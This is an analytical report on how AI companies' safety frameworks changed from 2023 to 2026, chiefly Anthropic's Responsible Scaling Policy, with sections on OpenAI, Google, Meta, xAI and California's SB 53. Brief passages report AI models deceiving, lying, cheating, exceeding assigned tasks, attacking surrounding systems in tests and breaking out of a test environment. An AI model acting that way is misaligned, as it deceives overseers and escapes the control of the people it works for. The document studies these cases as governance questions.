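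Version 2.0 also extended the three-month test interval to six months, after the company had missed it by three days. The review that found this delay also found three other shortfalls. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic had changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an update. It had not designed the tests in one field to give the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. It responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps, and to the late tests and the other two shortfalls by changing the policy's text.

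Some of those edits were sensible. Anthropic said that nobody could yet estimate a sixfold margin with confidence, and pretending to measure it would not have improved safety. But the company also concluded from the review that its policy needed more flexibility, which a company could conclude after missing almost any requirement.

Version 2.0 also introduced the first threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or if it caused "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one, measured by the effective compute of the world's most capable model. It estimated that computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, that better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training added a factor of 3. Together these gave about 35-fold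 growth a year. Two years of progress in one would mean growth of 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

### Changes just before the stricter safeguards applied

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model. It dropped this promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels. Anthropic said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

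Version 2.2 followed on 14 May and narrowed the range of thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Version 2.0 had included Anthropic's employees, except for highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. On 22 May, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the company for lowering its requirements at the last minute to meet them.

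Anthropic called the change minor and explained it in the policy's changelog, which also appears in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The main danger at this level was that large numbers of people would get a model without its safeguards and use it to make weapons. Anthropic thought this was less likely to happen through theft than through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The company added that few employees would be able to steal a model.

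That argument is weaker than it looks, because a single employee who put the weights online could give everyone an unguarded model. The exclusion makes sense only if such a leak is much less likely than a jailbreak. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of either likelihood.

Anthropic may have loosened the requirement when it did because it was about to fail it, or because staff discovered that it was badly written only when they tried to carry it out. Anthropic activated the safeguards as a precaution, without proof that the model had crossed the threshold, which counts against the idea that it was avoiding them altogether. But publishing the change months earlier would have given outsiders time to object before it mattered.

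### What version 3.0 replaced

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a written case about misaligned goals once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work.

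Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Subject | Before: version 2.2 | After: version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without the required safeguards; pause if they are not ready | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
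| Security against theft by states | Required once AI dramatically accelerates AI research | Recommended to the industry; Anthropic promises ambitious research projects on security |
| Models that help create new biological weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, but never defined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses |
| AI research thresholds | Two: doing an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatic acceleration | One: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
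| Reports | Reports on abilities and safeguards, with public summaries | A public Risk Report every three to six months |
| Plans | Non-binding notes on future safeguards | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Models that help novices make known weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | The same safeguards, kept or improved |

A new threshold in version 3.0 covers much of the same danger as the earlier entry-level threshold. It applies to models that could commit serious sabotage because people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive systems, and Anthropic has to report on it.

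Anthropic must still delay its work in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it must match them.

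A close race falls between these two cases if some companies are careful and others are not. Anthropic thinks it may face this situation, in which version 3.0 does not require a delay. The company would still have to publish a report giving its view of the risk and explaining why it was continuing. If its explanation relied heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, would both have to approve the report.

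Version 2.2 required Anthropic to stop unless it could justify continuing by pointing to its competitors, whereas version 3.0 allows it to continue unless its competitors' position gives it a reason to stop.

### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and an uncertain result was unlikely to do that.

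The company also found that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Finally, it argued that the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a study by RAND, a research organisation, that describes the highest of five security levels, SL5, as "currently not possible". But version 3.0 recommends only about SL4 for the most capable models, so SL5 is stricter than the standard Anthropic now wants the industry to meet.

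All three stemmed from the problem of competitors that had made no such promise. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

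Competitors alone can't explain the change, because the 2024 clause already covered them. Anthropic could have kept its promise and waited to use the clause until a competitor crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. Using the clause would have forced Anthropic to announce the decision at the time and admit how dangerous the situation was. The clause would not have helped if the required safeguards were impossible and every competitor was careful, but in that case a pause would have done Anthropic less harm.

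### Whether the promise was binding

Critics argued that Anthropic had led its staff and outsiders to believe the promise was binding, and that some of them had supported or joined the company because of it. There is a good deal of evidence for this in the early documents. In version 1.0, Anthropic called its main commitments "difficult, binding constraints" that might take effect within a year or two. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to the British government, described the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, published the essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, which argued that such policies were a better route to a pause than asking every lab to stop at once.

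Anthropic always described the policy as open to amendment, and it changed the policy through its published procedure, which requires board approval after consultation with the trust. But in the first version, Anthropic also described the amendments it expected. Most would be "incremental", such as adding a level or adjusting a test, and it mentioned substantial loosening only for an extreme emergency. Someone who read the whole document in 2023 would have expected the promise to stay in place even if the tests changed.

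When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it was candid about the policy's failures and explained its reasoning at length, but it didn't mention that it had withdrawn a promise to pause. It did describe the earlier commitment in the policy's introduction, where it also said that it can't follow its new recommendations alone. Version 3.0 as a whole was not a quiet rollback, because Anthropic announced and defended the rewrite. But most people read the announcement rather than the policy, and they had to learn about the rewrite's most important consequence from journalists.

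GovAI, the research centre that had analysed the White House commitments, gave the new version a mixed assessment, and comparing the texts also leads to a mixed view. The old reports focused on whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the matching safeguards were in place. The new Risk Reports must cover every public model and some internal ones, estimate the danger that remains after safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic considers its models dangerous in absolute terms, it must admit this even if its competitors' models are no better.

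The new policy requires less of the company after a bad finding. Under the old policy, the company had to stop or publicly invoke an exception if a finding was bad enough, whereas after a bad finding in a Risk Report it only has to explain itself. Chris Painter of METR also worried, in an interview with *Time*, that without clear thresholds danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

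### Would keeping the promise have been better?

The best defence of the revision is that Anthropic was unlikely to keep the promise, and that it is better to say so early than to break it later, because governments and staff can then plan for what the company will really do. Anthropic also says it could have formally kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that compliance was easy, which would have been worse than withdrawing it.

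Whether this defence works depends on how likely the company was to honour the promise. Suppose that honouring it would bring the public 100 units of benefit, and that breaking it would do 100 units of harm because people had relied on it. Leaving the promise in place is better than withdrawing it if the company is more than 50% likely to honour it. If honouring it would bring 300 units of benefit, because a pause at the right moment might prevent a disaster, the break-even point falls to 25%. So an unreliable promise can be worth leaving in place when the stakes are high. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how likely it was to honour the promise.

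A promise also affects behaviour before anyone has to honour it. Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons misuse, because it could not release certain models without them. The requirement to defend against theft by states would have put similar pressure on its security teams as dramatic acceleration approached. The roadmap is supposed to provide this pressure now, but missing one of its goals would embarrass Anthropic rather than delay a model, as the old policy would have done.

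Revising any promise also gives people reason to discount later ones, and Anthropic withdrew its best-known commitment before keeping it became burdensome. The company could have reduced this loss of trust by announcing the change a year ahead, or by letting an outside body decide whether the original conditions had become impossible. It did neither, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own judgement that the promise was unrealistic.

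Honesty is a stronger argument for dropping a requirement that was impossible to meet than one that was only expensive or uncomfortable to meet alone, because keeping an impossible requirement would have achieved little except a later breach. Anthropic's explanation combines the two kinds, and Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4 security, so no one could tell which kind it was.

### Four more versions by July

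Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Pausing was still a duty less than six weeks before version 3.1, which clarified that the company remained free to pause even when the policy didn't require it.

The same version changed how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. Version 3.0 called for "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each report, but the current text calls only for internal feedback. The changelog mentions a change to feedback but doesn't describe it. The notice on the policy page explains two other changes and describes the rest as smaller edits for style and clarity.

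Version 3.2 gave the trust more power over outside reviews. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses it if it can replace one of the few hundred or so specialists whose scarce expertise such a project would need. The earlier standard, significant help to a skilled team, was less specific and probably easier for a model to meet. But Anthropic also widened the range of weapons that count, which now includes those about as destructive as Covid-19 and not only those far more destructive.

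Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. It requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public Risk Report. It also lets the company show the complete report to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some information was too sensitive to share so widely. Other staff still see a version with minimal redactions, but fewer people can now check whether the company has left something important out of the public version.

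Another change between versions 3.0 and 3.4 is hard to find in the changelog. Under version 3.0, Risk Reports also had to cover an unreleased model used inside the company if it posed significantly more risk than the public ones, including the risk of helping someone make weapons. Under version 3.4, they have to cover an internal model only because of dangers from misalignment or automated research. There is a fair case for this change, since outsiders can't ask an unreleased model for help with a weapon unless they steal it. The changelog doesn't include that argument. Its closest entry, for version 3.3, mentions only that Anthropic refined its approach to updates about individual models.

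Anthropic has met some of its new goals quickly. By 2 April it had launched the security research projects it listed in February, and had replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. The company promises to try not to make a goal easier simply because it can't reach it. However, launching a project is a modest goal, and it is much easier to check whether a project has launched than whether it has made models harder to steal.

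### How the threshold for AI research changed

Version 3.4 also revised the threshold that mattered most by the end of the year. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research.

For the second test, the company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline rate. As in version 2.0, that means two years of progress in one year. Doubling the number of researchers, or the speed at which they work, would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

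The baseline is also stricter now. To meet the threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. For example, if progress would have slowed from 10 units a year to 5 without AI, but AI tools keep it at 10, AI has doubled the pace. The threshold is still not met, because progress is no faster than before.

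Anthropic made the change because it says the threshold should detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves itself ever faster, and steady progress isn't evidence of one. This is a sensible definition of the danger, but the change came only a week before 15 July, the date the August Risk Report covers, and it removed one way the models in that report might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) did include a section on the new definition, so readers could see that it had changed.

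METR, an outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that, even under the new definition, the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated in a second assessment that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders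 can't check the estimate closely. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.

### November 2026

In its plans to go public, Anthropic had warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told them it had done so. The company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In a document dated 9 November and published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated that the model itself had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

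The different versions of the policy would have required very different things at this point.

| Version | What Anthropic would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | It had no threshold for the pace of research. If tests showed a model close to the next safety level, pause training until that level had a definition and its security measures were in place. |
| 2.0 (2024) | Have at least ASL-3 security, with stronger security expected, and a strong case about the risk of misaligned goals. |
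| 2.2 (2025) | Have at least ASL-4 security, able to stop theft by state-level attackers, with a case about misaligned goals also expected. Without the required security, hold back or invoke the competitor clause. |
| 3.4 (2026) | Continue the planned safety work and publish Risk Reports. Get an outside review of any report that covers a model past the threshold and has important redactions. Delay only in the two situations that depend on competitors. |

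The comparison isn't exact, because versions 2.0 and 2.2 measured acceleration by the effective compute of the world's most capable model, and the same evidence might not have met that definition. Still, the same conclusion under version 2.2 would have required Anthropic either to show that it could stop a state from stealing its models or to announce that it was lowering the requirement because of a competitor. Anthropic had removed that obligation less than nine months earlier.

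Even the outside review may not be compulsory yet. Version 3.4 requires one when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. Anthropic has decided that its rate of progress crosses the threshold but that its newest released model does not, so it could argue that no model it has released triggers the requirement. This has made little practical difference so far, because METR had already reviewed the relevant part of the August report.

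Neither of the two situations that require a delay seems to apply. Amodei has said that the leading US companies are close together, so Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model. It also has little reason to believe that every competitor has contained the risk.

Anthropic slowed down anyway, through its November training delay and the release halt that Eadicicco reported. Its 19 October roadmap had already set a deadline of 15 January 2027 for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). These steps go beyond what the current policy requires at the threshold, and the company can reverse them without amending the policy.

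The next Risk Report is due by about February 2027. In it, Anthropic must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard it recommends to the rest of the industry, which includes protecting its models from theft by the most capable states. If it doesn't meet that standard, the policy requires it to explain why the benefits of continuing justify the risks.

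## Revised policies and missed promises at other AI companies

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund reported that eleven other companies had adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's by early 2026. They worried that some of these companies would use the withdrawal of Anthropic's pause promise as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But several companies had relaxed, dropped or failed to keep a promise before Anthropic changed its policy.

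### OpenAI's competitor clause

In the first version of its safety framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped that scale and kept two capability thresholds. A "High" model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger, such as helping an expert develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI can release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

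This rule was not clearly weaker, since the old scale also took safeguards into account. Other changes did narrow the framework. For example, OpenAI no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this change. OpenAI wrote in the framework that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would address it through its usage rules.

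The new version also contained a competitor clause. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Before doing so, the company must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's 2024 clause did not require Anthropic to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

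OpenAI could also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. It considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A careless release by another company raises that baseline, so the group might judge weaker safeguards sufficient. OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment.

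### How one company's weak safeguards can spread

Suppose companies A, B and C each face 1,000 serious attempts at misuse a year and block 90% of them, so 300 attempts succeed in total. C then cuts costs and blocks only 40%, which raises the total to 800. If A and B are allowed to match their least careful rival and also drop to 40%, the total reaches 1,800. C's decision adds 500 successful attempts, and the reactions of A and B add another 1,000.

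Defenders of competitor clauses would object that attackers move between companies. If they all moved to C, 1,800 of the 3,000 attempts would succeed whatever A and B did, and strict safeguards there would only inconvenience honest customers. If half of the attackers at A and B moved to C, 1,300 attempts would succeed with strict safeguards at A and B and 1,800 without them. A clause therefore does a lot of harm unless attackers switch companies easily.

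OpenAI's conditions should prevent the worst of these outcomes, because they bar it from lowering its safeguards if that would meaningfully increase the overall risk. But OpenAI estimates that risk itself, and it would have to guess how many attackers would switch. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak, since blocking 41% of attempts would satisfy it in this example. The clause also has no end date. If C went back to blocking 90%, OpenAI would have no stated duty to restore its own safeguards.

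The more rivals a company has, the more likely at least one of them is to be careless. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of a careless release in a given year, the chance of at least one such release is 19% with two rivals and 69% with eleven.

The argument about attackers switching also applies only to misuse by people. If a company's own model might break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, a rival's poor security does not reduce that danger. OpenAI's clause covers a whole capability area, such as cybersecurity, and does not separate misuse by people from the risk that a model acts on its own.

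Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if those safeguards are more effective and cost about the same. They encourage other companies to make the same commitment.

### How other frameworks treat rivals

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI handled the problem in different ways in the frameworks they published in 2025.

| Framework | How rivals' behaviour matters | Must the company announce a change? |
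|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Yes, if it uses the clause |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | No specific requirement |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome | No specific requirement |
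| xAI, August 2025 | Its main limits are test scores, which do not depend on rivals | Not applicable |

Google DeepMind's term is broader than OpenAI's. OpenAI is bound by its commitments unless it has a reason to relax them, while Google DeepMind presented some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it might not adopt alone. It argued, as Anthropic did a year later, that some protections are of little use to society unless every leading developer has them.

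Meta's definition of danger took competitors' models into account. If a competitor had already released a model that could help people carry out the same attack, Meta's model would no longer "uniquely" enable it. Meta could then give its model a lower risk rating without relaxing any rule. This makes sense as a measure of how much harm one more model adds, but two companies that had each released such a model could each cite the other's to justify a lower rating.

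xAI's numbers are easier to check. It aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about making weapons, and to lie in less than half of the cases on a test of honesty called MASK. A fixed number prevents a company from loosening its standard whenever a rival does, but it is only as protective as the number itself, and a model that lies 49% of the time on such a test would pass.

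### What OpenAI did when a model reached its highest threshold

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. It would "halt further development" until it had specified suitable safeguards for that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on that version, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be.

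OpenAI still had not updated the framework on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra. It paused only some of its work on Astra, and on 28 August it restarted the large training run it had put on hold. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

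OpenAI justified the release by arguing that its own safeguards were sufficient, rather than by relying on its competitor clause, and it published some evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and monitoring were supposed to catch some of the rest.

These were real restrictions, but the framework had not defined them in advance. A halt that lasts until a company specifies a standard can end as soon as the company writes one. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices" at the end of September.

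### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

Google published new principles without the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the new direction in a blog post, citing global competition for leadership in AI and an increasingly complex geopolitical situation. They argued that democracies should lead the technology's development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google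 promises in the new principles to apply human oversight and due diligence in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google publicly defended a general shift in its principles, but Hassabis and Manyika did not tell readers that the company had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Journalists found that out by comparing the old and new principles. The withdrawal was more open than silently abandoning a practice, but the omission made it partly a quiet rollback.

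The reasons support dropping the weapons part of the pledge better than the surveillance part. Someone who believes democracies need advanced weapons to deter their enemies could reasonably want Google to help build them. It is harder to see why competition required Google to drop its promise on surveillance, which ruled out only surveillance that violated accepted norms.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The award does not show that Google has built a weapon, and the company had sold services to armed forces while the old pledge was in effect. The change to the pledge has a more certain effect on employees who object to a weapons project. They could previously point to a sentence that prohibited it, but now have to argue that it breaches international law or lacks proper oversight.

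### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI never withdrew its best-known promise about safety research. In July 2023, it announced a team to work on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this problem over the next four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Several people familiar with the team's work told *Fortune* that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never received anything close to 20%.

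US senators asked OpenAI that summer whether it would honour the promise. The company replied that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the 20% figure in public. In the original announcement, OpenAI did say it expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports this reading. But the announcement was about controlling superintelligent systems, and "safety" covers much more than that, including filters for products already on sale.

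The amount is also unclear. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 three years later. A fifth of the original amount would be 20 units, or 2% of the later total, while a fifth of the later total would be 200 units. Altman's wording suggests the larger amount, for a broader purpose.

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored. Under the broad reading, the company could count this toward its promise, even though watching today's models for break-ins is not the long-term research it announced in 2023. The promise's four-year period ends in July 2027. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how much computing power it used for each kind of safety work, but its replies in 2024 did not include these figures.

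### Safety reports that arrived late or not at all

In the 2023 White House commitments, companies promised to publish reports on all significant new models they released to the public. They did not promise to publish them on the day of release, but a later report cannot help people decide whether to start using a model, and outsiders cannot use it to raise objections before the launch.

| Model | Release | Safety report | The company's explanation |
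|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | An adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google initially said it would publish a report when Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available. But it had opened the "experimental" model to free users within days of the launch. The first report was six pages long, and critics said it contained too little about dangerous capabilities. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

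OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 was more consistent with its own rules, because its framework requires tests mainly for models that might reach a new threshold. But both companies relied on labels they applied themselves. A company that promises to report on every "significant" or "frontier" model can still decide that a particular model doesn't qualify.

xAI also missed a deadline for its framework. It published a draft in February 2025 and planned to release a revised version within three months, but did so only in August. Nobody had to change the promise for it to lose three months of its effect.

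Outsiders can see that a report is missing, but have more trouble finding out whether a company still has the staff to do the work. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for reviewing test results, but does not commit the company to keeping a minimum number of staff to run the tests.

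### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI did hold to a safety standard in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due in October for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI's researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for instructions. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

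Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a relatively small loss for OpenAI because customers already had a new model to use. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Still, OpenAI gave up a model it had expected to be much better at working without human help.

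The failure would also have made the model a worse product. A business that lets an AI system send emails or change code has an obvious reason to avoid one that lies about what it has done. OpenAI's commercial interest therefore matched its safety standard. The two are less likely to match when a model is obedient and useful but could help a few customers make a weapon.

OpenAI could also compare GPT-6.1 with GPT-6 Astra, which it had described at the beginning of September as its most aligned model so far. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding computer systems in 56% of trials, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Researchers who found worse behaviour in a successor could show colleagues that releasing it would be a step backwards. But OpenAI had not published a passing score, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short or whether an earlier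 model would have passed.

The timing made a release riskier for OpenAI's reputation. The company was still dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development that same month, according to a photo caption in The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also preparing to go public. An expected share sale can push a company to release products quickly, but another serious incident could have frightened investors.

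Competition did not prevent the decision, even though OpenAI had a competitor clause for such pressure. Rivals' behaviour would have been a poor excuse here, because another company's deceptive model does not make OpenAI's any safer. The case is encouraging evidence that staff can stop a release, but weaker evidence that they could do so if the company had no other new model to sell and the danger fell mainly on people who were not its customers.

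### Tracking changes across companies

Most comparisons of safety frameworks describe them at one point in time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies' policies on features such as conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy, but it does not measure whether each framework has become stricter or looser. The Future of Life Institute has graded companies' safety practices several times since 2024, but its grades cover much more than the frameworks, so a change in a grade does not show how a company's promises have changed. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including some unannounced ones.

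No systematic study seems to have sorted these edits by whether they strengthened or weakened a duty and whether the company explained them. Most of the edits that attract attention weakened a duty, which could lead people to overlook the ones that strengthened one. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision, for example, added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI's 2025 version made self-improving AI a separate category with its own thresholds, though it also removed persuasion.

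Researchers would also have to follow more than one document for each company. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It kept the separate Preparedness Framework for its broader approach, including practices that go beyond the law. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the two documents can define catastrophic risk differently. Moving a duty from one document to the other may change who can enforce it, even if the wording stays the same.

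## Laws and oversight that make a safety policy harder to weaken

A company that no longer wants to keep a safety promise can quietly stop keeping it or openly rewrite it. Laws and outside reviewers change the consequences of each choice.

Suppose a promised safety test costs a company $5 million. If the company secretly skips the test, it has a 20% chance of being caught and losing $10 million through lost trust. Skipping therefore costs $2 million on average, which is less than the test. A law that adds a $1 million fine for companies that are caught raises that average only to $2.2 million. If the law also protects staff who report violations, and the chance of discovery rises to 60%, skipping costs $6.6 million on average and running the test is cheaper. But if the company can remove the test from its policy at a cost of $3 million in bad publicity, it will do that instead, so the law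 makes the company drop the test openly but doesn't get the test run.

### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 and has no end date. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, such as a model helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

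The framework must address ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the dangers of models used only inside the company. The developer must review it at least once a year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a "material modification". The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

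AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full act, which sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue for it. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest company with these duties. The act does not define what counts as one violation, so a long breach could cost a company at most $1 million or much more.

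A stronger version of the bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom has also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*.

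SB 53 also avoids a weakness of the 2023 White House commitments, which did not come back into force if the regulation that replaced them ended. California's emergency services office can let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, but it must withdraw that permission if the federal rule stops being equivalent. The state duty then applies again.

### Whether a company could delete a promise to pause

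SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it will apply safeguards and review them before releasing a model, but the developer chooses its own thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. It does not have to promise a pause. If it promises in its framework to stop training until its safeguards are ready, the law requires it to keep that promise for as long as the promise remains in the framework.

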